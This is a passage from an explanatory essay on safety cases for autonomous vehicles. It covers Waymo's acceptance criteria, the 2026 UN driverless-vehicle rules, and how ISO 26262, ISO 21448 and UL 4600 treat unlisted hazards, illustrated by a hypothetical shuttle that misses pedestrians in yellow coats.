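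Waymo does not officially rely on a single total either. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes the company's approach, which aims at an "absence of unreasonable risk" and sets acceptance criteria along several dimensions, including how severe a conflict could be, whether the vehicle started it and whether the system was working normally. Waymo's position is therefore closer to Koopman and Widen's than the slogan "safer than a human driver" suggests, although they observe that Waymo has used the comparison with human drivers as its main public message.

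A quantitative risk norm could include separate limits for particular groups. Warg and colleagues point out that it would hardly be acceptable to use up the whole budget of deaths on children because children are harder for the vehicle to avoid. But the company can set limits only for groups that somebody has listed. Nobody would have thought of people in yellow coats as a group until the network failed to detect them. A finite list of protected groups can therefore be incomplete, just as a finite list of dimensions can.

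### What rules and standards require

No major rule requires a manufacturer to list every scenario, and the new international rules set no numerical limit on the remaining risk. A United Nations forum adopted these rules, the first global ones for fully driverless systems, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They consist of two closely matched texts. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that one is a regulation for places such as the European Union and Japan, where manufacturers need official approval before they sell a vehicle. The other is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and it is binding only in countries that write it into national law.

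The regulation is not yet in force. According to a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

Under both texts, a manufacturer must use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech adds that officials will check whether the manufacturer's scenario analysis covers "reasonably foreseeable conditions", and that the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in service and report significant safety events. According to the records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely on these measures more than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets manufacturers explain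 how they apply the comparison with a careful driver and does not presume that any one approach is better than the others.

This flexibility makes sense because there is little agreement on method, but two manufacturers could meet the same requirement with very different amounts of evidence about what they have left out.

The technical standards behind such safety cases differ in what they require to be acceptable, as Koopman and Widen explain:

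| Standard | Risk that must be acceptable | Treatment of unlisted dangers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | The risk from each hazard that a malfunction could cause | No explicit requirement to estimate the total risk of the vehicle |
| ISO 21448 | The risk from gaps in the specification or limits of performance | Reduce the unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains |
| UL 4600 | The overall risk of the vehicle, as its safety case defines it | Long lists of prompts about unusual conditions |

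ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", so it leaves the threshold to society. Favarò and colleagues take two more terms from ISO 21448. An acceptance criterion defines an acceptable level of risk, and a validation target is a value that a company uses to argue that it has met the criterion. For the shuttle, the criterion could be at most one failure to brake in a million encounters, and the target three million encounters without a failure.

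ISO 21448 comes closest to addressing the open-world problem because it has a separate category for unknown hazardous scenarios. But Koopman and Widen point out that it depends on the assumption that engineers can make their specifications complete enough before deployment. The standard therefore relies on completeness up to an acceptable residual risk, and a company claiming such completeness must still use one of the imperfect methods for estimating what is missing.

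Under the UN rules, the shuttle's manufacturer could probably get its scenario analysis accepted without testing a yellow coat, because an inspector would have little reason to think the colour mattered. If the shuttle then seriously injured somebody in yellow, the manufacturer would have to report the collision, and an investigation might find the cause. A near miss could also reveal the cause, if somebody noticed it and asked why the shuttle had not braked.
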